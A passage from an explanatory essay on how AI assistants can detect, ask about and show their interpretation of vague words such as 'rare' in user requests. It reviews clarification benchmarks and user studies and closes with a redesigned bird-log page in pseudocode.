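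The experiment's 388 participants judged email addresses, said which online articles they would read, or said when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread. GPT-4 questioned each person in the GATE groups for five minutes, using invented borderline cases, yes-or-no questions, or open questions. Other participants wrote a description of their preferences. For the articles, two more groups labelled examples from an existing collection. Everyone then judged new cases, and the researchers measured how much probability GPT-4 had given to each person's answers.

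Yes-or-no questions beat written descriptions on all three tasks, although the study was too small to establish this for the bread task. Across all three kinds of question, GATE did better than written descriptions in 6 of 10 comparisons of final accuracy, and in 7 of 10 when the score also rewarded learning quickly. Participants generally found answering questions no more demanding than writing a description, and often less demanding.

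Open questions did particularly well for articles, where they clearly beat labelling examples. Most people can describe their hobbies, but few can readily say which symbols an email address may contain. *Rare* is probably more like the email task, at least for choosing the cutoff.

GATE relied on GPT-4, now an old model, to choose questions using its own judgment, without calculating any expected gain. The results show that being asked questions can help people convey what they want, but they don't show how well a current model would choose its questions.

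### Tests with simulated users

More recent studies mostly use simulated users instead of human participants, so that researchers can test many models on the same requests. Huo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *BIRD-INTERACT*, built 900 tasks in which a model must write a database query for a user whose request leaves something out. For example, one request is to "find elderly people", without an age. The reference query selects people over 80, and the simulated user reveals this only if the model asks. A model that assumed 65 would fail, even if 65 is a reasonable cutoff.

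GPT-5 completed 8.67 percent of the 600 tasks in the main set when it had to follow a fixed pattern of conversation, and 17 percent when it could decide when to ask questions and when to explore the database. These low scores were partly due to poor questions. When the researchers gave GPT-5 the answers that two other models had obtained from the user, noticeably more of its queries were correct. But the tasks also require writing long, difficult queries and handling a follow-up request, so the scores don't measure clarification alone.

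In *ABISS*, Sullutrone, Sala and colleagues (2026) tried to separate recognizing a problem in a question from solving it. They tested eight open-weight models on questions about two collections of databases. For example, "List recent courses" doesn't say how recent. In one condition, the model first classified the problem itself. In another, it started the conversation without classifying the problem, and in a third, the researchers told it the correct category. The table shows average results for the ambiguous questions, which include vague ones.

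| What the model started with | Asked at least one question | Correct queries, first collection | Correct queries, second collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own classification | 40.9% | 17.6% | 22.6% |
| No classification | 66.9% | 21.1% | 26.7% |
| The correct category | 99.5% | 32.3% | 39.8% |

Models asked for clarification least often after classifying the question themselves, probably because they didn't ask when they had misclassified an ambiguous question as clear. Even when they had the correct category and asked, most of their queries were wrong. Mistakes in the answer key may explain some of these errors, since experts who checked a sample of the material judged only 75 percent of the reference queries correct.

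*Interactive Evaluation of Language Models for Data Analysis* (Dutta, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) introduces ConDABench, a collection of 1,420 problems taken from 338 published articles and notebooks. In its running example, the user asks how the ratings of "low-budget" horror films relate to their budgets, and the source article reports a correlation of −0.1259 without giving a cutoff for *low-budget*. A model tries different cutoffs until its code reproduces that figure, and the simulated user then gives this cutoff, $1 million, to any assistant that asks. Having a specific cutoff makes the problem gradable, but the article's author may have used another one that produces nearly the same correlation.

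These benchmarks contain less evidence about cutoffs than their examples suggest. Sullutrone and colleagues tested models on 2,080 questions, split equally among 13 categories. Of these, 160 concern a vague word such as *recent*, and 320 concern which column the user means, such as a student's personal or university email address. Because each category has the same number of questions by design, these counts don't show how often real users leave each thing open. Huo and colleagues also separate vague words like *recent* from unclear columns, such as *status* in a database that records both account status and login status. Many of the other gaps they include are neither kind, such as how many decimal places to show. ConDABench groups its problems by question type, such as a forecast or an open-ended analysis, so it has no separate score for cutoffs.

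A model could therefore score higher on any of these benchmarks by choosing columns better and still be just as bad at finding out what someone means by *rare*.

### Asking enough questions, and making them easy to answer

Models may recognize a useful question and still not ask it. *Beyond Correctness* (Li, Gong and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 171 tasks from BIRD-Interact that it could solve when given all the missing information. It got 22.8 percent right without asking anything and 74.3 percent when it could ask. On average, it asked about only 2.6 of the 3.6 ambiguities in each task. In 40.4 percent of tasks, it got the right result despite leaving at least one ambiguity unresolved, so it had guessed well or found a clue in the database.

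Requiring the model to ask ten questions instead of two raised accuracy from 64.9 percent to 88.9 percent. But of the roughly ten questions it then asked, on average only 4.8 concerned the known ambiguities, 2.9 were about unimportant details, and 1.8 were ones the simulated user couldn't answer. A real user would probably find it tedious to answer all ten.

The researchers also told the model to plan its questions first. It planned 4.1 on average but asked 3.3, often because a few answers had made it confident enough to start writing the query. Their remedy, PlanPool, keeps the planned questions in a list outside the conversation. The model can add questions or drop ones that are no longer needed, but it can't submit a query until the list is empty. PlanPool raised the share of tasks in which the model both resolved every ambiguity and got the right answer from 42.1 to 49.1 percent, and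 the model asked about one more question per task. On a second set of 225 tasks, PlanPool also covered more ambiguities, but its overall accuracy was 67.1 percent, the same as for a model with no constraint on how it asked questions.

Changing the form of the questions can make them easier to answer. In *ARCS* (Hu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), the model offers a choice of meanings where there are only a few, and a range of values where the user has to set a cutoff. One example is a request for "the total revenue for each nation in 1995". Revenue can be before or after discounts and can include or exclude returned goods. The nation can be the customer's or the supplier's, and the year can apply to any of four dates. These options combine into 32 interpretations, but the user can pick one by making four separate choices.

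With o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, this format led to correct queries in 42.4 percent of tasks, compared with 43.7 percent for ordinary conversation. The simulated user's estimated effort, based on how much text it read and wrote, fell by nearly half. Eight people who tried both formats also found the choices less frustrating, rating their frustration at 2.0 out of 7, compared with 2.9 for conversation. The group is too small to settle the matter, but its ratings fit the idea that recognizing a meaning is easier than putting it into words.

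Finding the ambiguities is still the hard part. GPT-6 Sol wrote the correct query in 74.6 percent of tasks when it was given the user's intended meanings, but in only 51.8 percent when it had to find the ambiguities itself. The older GPT-5 reached 57.9 percent because it found the full set of ambiguities more often. However, every list it produced included at least one needless or faulty entry. The accuracy score doesn't penalize these entries, though a user would. Hu and colleagues also told their annotators to avoid phrases as vague as "good players", so the benchmark leaves out some of the hardest requests.

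### When answering changes what the user means

A simulated user's meaning is fixed from the start. Sullutrone and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated users, unlike real people, never give vague answers or change their minds.

In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues studied nine practitioners who were grading a language model's outputs. The practitioners needed criteria in order to grade, but grading also changed their criteria. They added new ones after seeing faults they hadn't expected, and reinterpreted old ones as they saw more outputs. The researchers call this criteria drift, and they argue that some criteria depend on the particular outputs a person has seen, so nobody could have written them all down beforehand.

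On the bird page, drift means the birdwatcher's early answers may rest on a different idea of *rare* than her later ones. She might call the pheasant rare in the second question, then see it in yellow beside the waxwing and realize that she wants birds worth telling her neighbours about. A method that treats the pheasant answer as permanent would keep the wrong rule, and one that treats it as a random mistake would average two meanings together. It is better for the assistant to show her the earlier answers alongside the result, let her change them, and give the latest ones more weight if they conflict.

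Some psychologists would go further and say that she had no meaning to discover until someone asked. In a 1971 experiment, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people two bets, one with a good chance of a small prize and one with a small chance of a large prize. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. If they already had a preference, choosing and pricing should have revealed the same one. Psychologists call preferences "constructed" when they form during the questioning.

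An assistant's question could have this effect on *rare*. Asking the birdwatcher about the pheasant may remind her of all the pheasants on the farms she avoids, and so lead her to a regional definition she wouldn't have reached otherwise. The assistant would then report that definition as what she had meant, even though its question had led her to it.

Li, Tamkin and colleagues tested whether GPT-4's questions shifted people's preferences and found no such effect. People who had answered the questions accepted each test case about as often as people who had only written a description. This is evidence against large shifts in one direction, but the questions could still have moved some people one way and others the opposite way. Writing a description also makes people think about their preferences, so the comparison doesn't show what they would have said without any prompting. Participants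 also reported that the questions raised considerations they hadn't thought of, as one would expect if the questions were shaping their preferences.

An assistant can test for the problem by finding the cutoff a second time with the questions in a different order. The search above began with the 30th species and ended at 12. If she instead starts from the rarest bird, moves up the list one species at a time and again stops at 12, the order probably didn't matter much, but if she stops at 20, it did. An order effect is mostly harmless for her own page, because a cutoff she settles on while answering is still her choice. It matters more when a manager defines *qualified* this way, because an applicant could lose an interview based on which CV the assistant asked about first.

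## Showing the choice in the finished tool

Even if an assistant doesn't ask the birdwatcher any questions, it can still let her see and change what it decided. It can show the choice on the page itself, where she can reconsider it every time she opens the page.

The easiest way to show the choice is to put a sentence beside the result, such as "Yellow birds: seen on under 5 percent of your outings." A named setting also lets her change the cutoff, and a slider lets her watch birds turn yellow as she moves it. If "rare" could mean a few different things, the page can show the results side by side, with one column for birds she seldom sees and another for birds that are scarce in the region. The page can also list every species in order of rarity and mark the ones that count as rare.

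### Marking some items or hiding the rest

In 2019, Hearst and colleagues asked 274 online workers how software should answer a question about a month's grocery spending. Each person saw one of three questions: which expense "is the highest", which expenses "are highest", or which "are high". They also saw one of three sets of amounts, drawn as bars. One set had a few large amounts followed by a steep drop, another had no clear break between high and low, and the third had plateaus separated by big drops. Each person then picked a favourite from four charts, two showing all the bars and two showing only the top ones.

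| Chart | Share who preferred it |
|---|---|
| All the bars, with the top several highlighted | 56% |
| All the bars, with only the top one highlighted | 24% |
| Only the top bar, or only the top several | 20% |

The researchers expected people who asked for the single highest expense to want one highlighted bar, at least where one amount stood out, but participants preferred to see more context. Where the top amounts formed a plateau, most people chose several highlighted bars even for "is the highest", and one pointed out a five-way tie. Where there was no clear break, no chart got a majority for either question with *highest*, although people largely agreed when the question used *high*. Tableau's Ask Data, a commercial product of the time, showed only the top item for questions with *highest*, which few participants wanted.

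Highlighting also makes a badly placed cutoff easier to spot. Of the ten payments in the earlier example, the modified z-score rule flags £100 and £90. If the page shows only those two, the user has no reason to think anything is missing. If it shows all ten in order of size, she can see £80 just below the highlighted pair and far above the next payment, £30, and may decide it belongs with them. The two-standard-deviation rule flags nothing, so a filtered page would be blank, while the full list would still show three large payments at the top.

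Hearst and colleagues designed their charts with this room for error in mind, but they measured which chart people liked, not whether people caught mistakes. They took the number of highlighted bars from Schmidt and colleagues' data on *tall*, so no participant saw a badly placed cutoff. Participants saw static charts rather than a working program, and the only adjective was *high*. Very long lists may also need a different design. For a mailbox with 20,000 emails, a page could show the flagged emails and the next ten below the cutoff.

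The original bird page already highlights some birds instead of hiding the others, but it doesn't sort all the birds by rarity, so one that just missed the cutoff could be anywhere on the page.

### Menus and sliders before chatbots

Designers of chart software worked on ways for users to correct a program's interpretation years before people used language models for this. *DataTone* (Gao, Dontcheva and colleagues, 2015) describes a program that immediately draws a chart based on its best guess and adds menus for the ambiguous parts of the request. If someone asks for medals in "hockey and skating", the menus offer ice or field hockey, and figure, speed or short-track skating. The program stores each correction and gives recent ones more weight when interpreting later questions.

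Sixteen people tried it, and 14 preferred it to IBM's Watson Analytics, which responded to a question with a list of questions it could answer. All but one of the 16 used the menus. For most of the session, though, they had to make a chart that demonstrated a given fact, so they could check the chart against that fact, whereas the birdwatcher has no such fact to check her yellow rows against.

*Eviza* (Setlur, Battersby and colleagues, 2016) added sliders for vague words. For "large earthquakes near California", it showed earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more within 100 miles of the state, with a slider for each number. The outside source it used classed magnitude 5 as *moderate*, and the designers relied on users to move the slider if the guess was too high or too low.

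At least two of the 12 people who tested the program didn't notice the sliders at first, because the sliders were below the chart. Another person asked for *recent* earthquakes and expected to set a range of dates, but got a control for how many of the latest ones to show. A slider only moves the cutoff on the quantity the program picked, so users can't use it to choose a different quantity. Setlur and Kumar's later program let users change both the quantity and the cutoff.

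Sliders are harder to add when a model judges each item. An email filter could display the instruction the model follows, but yes-or-no answers have no threshold for a slider to adjust. The filter could ask the model for scores from 0 to 100 instead, though the models that Wong and colleagues tested mostly gave scores near 0 or 100.

### Finding the assumptions in generated code

The designers of those chart programs knew which kinds of words to expect and could build controls for them. An agent that writes a new page first has to work out what it has assumed. *AssumptionMiner*, from July 2026, defines an implicit assumption by three conditions:

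1. The request doesn't state it.
2. The code behaves as if it were true.
3. At least one alternative also fits the request but makes the program behave differently on some input.

The one-percent cutoff in the bird loop meets all three, because the birdwatcher never mentioned it, the loop applies it, and a slightly higher cutoff could highlight more species.

The tool has a model compare the request with the code and write a record for each assumption. A record for this cutoff might look like this:

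| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Description | A species is rare if it makes up less than 1% of log entries |
| Reason | The log is the only data available |
| Alternatives | Under 5% of outings; under 5% of regional checklists |
| Confidence | 0.9 |
| Severity | High |
| Code | The lines that calculate and test `share` |
| Category | ? |

To fill in the code field, the tool searches the program for words from the description and the alternatives, then narrows each match to a small piece of code. On 109 assumptions that two developers checked, it found roughly the right lines 57 percent of the time. A plain keyword search did so 61 percent of the time, but the tool's selections matched the right lines more closely on average. Using a language model for this step raised the figure to 64 percent.

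The user can then edit the description or choose an alternative, and the tool rewrites only the linked code. In tests on 180 tasks, this method changed less of the program than the others did, but only 83.3 percent of its revised programs compiled, compared with all of those from the other methods. The failures happened mainly because changing one decision broke code that depended on another. Switching the bird page to regional checklists could fail this way if the tool rewrote the cutoff but not the code that loads the data.

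The 180 tasks contained 676 assumptions, a mean of 3.8 per task, in programs that averaged fewer than 11 lines. GPT-4o wrote the answer key, and the developers checked it for only 30 tasks. The best result without GPT-4o was an F1 of 0.816, from two open models combined. That score counts an assumption as found if its category matches one in the key, so a model gets credit for reporting a decision about errors even if it describes the wrong one. When the description also had to match, the score fell to 0.66. Newer models would probably do better.

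The categories are a bigger problem for the birdwatcher:

| Category | Tasks with at least one such assumption |
|---|---|
| Checking the input | 86% |
| Handling errors | 81% |
| Performance | 76% |
| Format of data and results | 75% |
| Storage | 4% |
| Security | 3% |

None of these covers the meaning of a word in the request, which is why the last field of the record above has a question mark. Most of the tasks come from two standard collections of short programming exercises. One of the paper's examples asks for two numbers in a list that add up to a target, without specifying what to return if no pair does. Few such exercises are likely to depend on a word like *rare*. The tool asks the model for every decision that the request doesn't require, so it might well report the one percent but put it in the wrong category. Its scores don't show how often it would find such an assumption,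 and testing that would require a seventh category and new tasks.

The tool also sometimes reports assumptions that the code doesn't contain, such as login tokens that expire after an hour. A programmer can check the code and reject these, but the birdwatcher would probably believe them.

### Whether people act on what they see

*AssumptionMiner* leaves open whether its records help people make better decisions. *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (2024) tested a similar idea with 18 people who regularly analysed data. They used an AI tool for tasks such as finding the top five highly rated Nivea products. The researchers chose tasks that the AI always failed without help. Two versions of the tool showed the AI's assumptions in editable boxes, and the third listed them as fixed text in an ordinary chat.

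People felt more in control with the editable versions and found checking easier. One said that with fixed text they would "just go with it". Even so, in 31 of 108 attempts people said they had finished while errors remained. This happened 13 times with the fixed text and 10 and 8 times with the two editable versions, a difference that could be chance. The researchers had told participants that they were responsible for finding the AI's mistakes, so ordinary users may well miss more.

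People seem to fix more problems when they can revise a step directly from a warning. In *MUSE* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026), 15 people did data science tasks with an AI agent. Two groups of five received warnings about doubtful steps, generated by the same method, but only one group could revise a step directly from its warning. That group resolved an average of 2.8 warnings, compared with 0.8 in the other, though its tool also differed in other ways.

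People mostly acted on warnings about method, such as one that the agent had tested a model on only a single split of the data, and these drew seven requests for revision. Warnings about how the agent had interpreted the data or the subject drew only two revisions and one question, although unverified assumptions about how the data were organized made up 56 percent of all warnings. A warning about whether *rare* means rare in this log would also concern interpretation, so the birdwatcher might ignore it. Chen and colleagues suggest that people respond to warnings that come with a clear fix and ignore those that require knowledge of the subject. The birdwatcher knows about birds, so she may be more willing to respond than their participants were.

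Too many statements can tire people. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 16 employees of a technology company used a side panel while an agent built a web app or made a video. The panel listed 54 decisions the agent had made on points the request left open, and 58 ideas to explore. Participants opened 40 percent of these items, though they could read the short headings without opening them. Some noticed gaps in their own instructions, and six discovered unwanted decisions while the agent was still working. But the typical rating for mental effort was 5 out of 7 with the panel and 2.5 without it.

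One participant, a designer, wanted to know where the spacing and the font came from. She had no use for a note about the agent's choice of algorithm, because she had deliberately left that choice to the agent. The birdwatcher would likewise care more about how the page defines "rare" than about how it stores her log.

*Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that shows programmers five design questions at a time, because too many at once overwhelmed them in early trials. The tool keeps the answers in a list that the programmer can edit, and writes tests for each answer. In a study, 14 programmers understood the finished code more accurately with this tool than with an ordinary planning agent. But they had made many of the decisions themselves, so the study doesn't show what effect a list of the agent's own decisions would have.

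Showing where a result comes from may also increase people's trust in it. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), people rated a chatbot's correct statements as more accurate when citations linked them to the underlying analysis. A clear label on the bird page could also increase trust, which would be a problem if the definition were wrong.

All these studies are fairly small, and most participants work with software or data. None measured how often people notice that a tool has misread a vague word.

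### Putting the most important choices first

If people will read only a few statements, the page should begin with the choices that affect the result most. The severity rating in *AssumptionMiner* is a model's opinion, which the user can override. An agent with the bird log can instead measure the effect by changing one choice at a time and running the page again, a small version of multiverse analysis. Suppose the page now highlights species seen on under 5 percent of outings, which gives 12 yellow species out of 60. With invented figures, the results might be as follows:

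| Current choice | Alternative | Species that change colour |
|---|---|---|
| Outings in her log | Regional checklists | 8, including the pheasant |
| All outings | Only those since she moved house | 6 |
| Under 5% | Under 3% | 4 |
| Under 5% | 5% or less | 1, the kingfisher |
| Ties in alphabetical order | Most recent sighting first | 0 |

The first three belong at the top of the page. The fourth is unnecessary because moving the slider slightly above 5 percent has the same effect. The last can go in a list of details that she can open. The page should count and name the birds that change, because some matter more to her than others.

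Because the method changes one choice at a time, it can miss choices that matter only in combination. It also covers only the alternatives on the agent's list, as a full multiverse analysis would.

### The bird page, rewritten

The new version turns the three choices into settings:

```
limit  = 5%              (slider)
source = my outings      (menu: my outings, regional checklists)
start  = first outing    (date picker)

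records = all records in source since start
for each species in my log:
    share = records that include the species / all records

sort the species by share, lowest first
for each species:
    show the species and its share
    if share < limit:
        highlight(species)

write above the list: "Yellow = on under [limit] of [source]
                       since [start]"
```

The sentence above the list takes its values from the settings that control the highlighting. If the agent had typed "under 5 percent" as ordinary text, the sentence would become false as soon as she moved the slider. She sees the sentence and the controls first, where she is less likely to overlook them than at the bottom of the page. Below them is the full list, part of which looks like this:

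| Species | Outings (of 120) | Share | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waxwing | 1 | 0.8% | yes |
| Pheasant | 2 | 1.7% | yes |
| Barn owl | 3 | 2.5% | yes |
| … | | | |
| Grey wagtail | 5 | 4.2% | yes |
| Kingfisher | 6 | 5.0% | no |
| … | | | |
| House sparrow | 96 | 80.0% | no |

The kingfisher is the first bird below the yellow rows, so she can see how narrowly it missed the cutoff. If she thinks it belongs with the others, she can move the slider to 6 percent to include it. If she thinks the pheasant shouldn't be highlighted, she can change the menu to regional checklists, and the pheasant loses its highlight while the waxwing and the barn owl stay yellow. She can make these changes without asking the agent to rewrite code, so they can't break the program the way regenerated code sometimes does.

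The agent can also add a test like the ones Kasibatla and colleagues attach to each decision. The test would check that, with the original settings, a species seen on 5 of 120 outings is yellow and one seen on 6 is not. If the agent later changes the rule by accident, the test fails and the agent can fix it before she sees the page.

If she means winter visitors, no setting will pick them out. But the sentence above the list says that it is based on how often each bird turns up, so she knows what to ask the agent to change.
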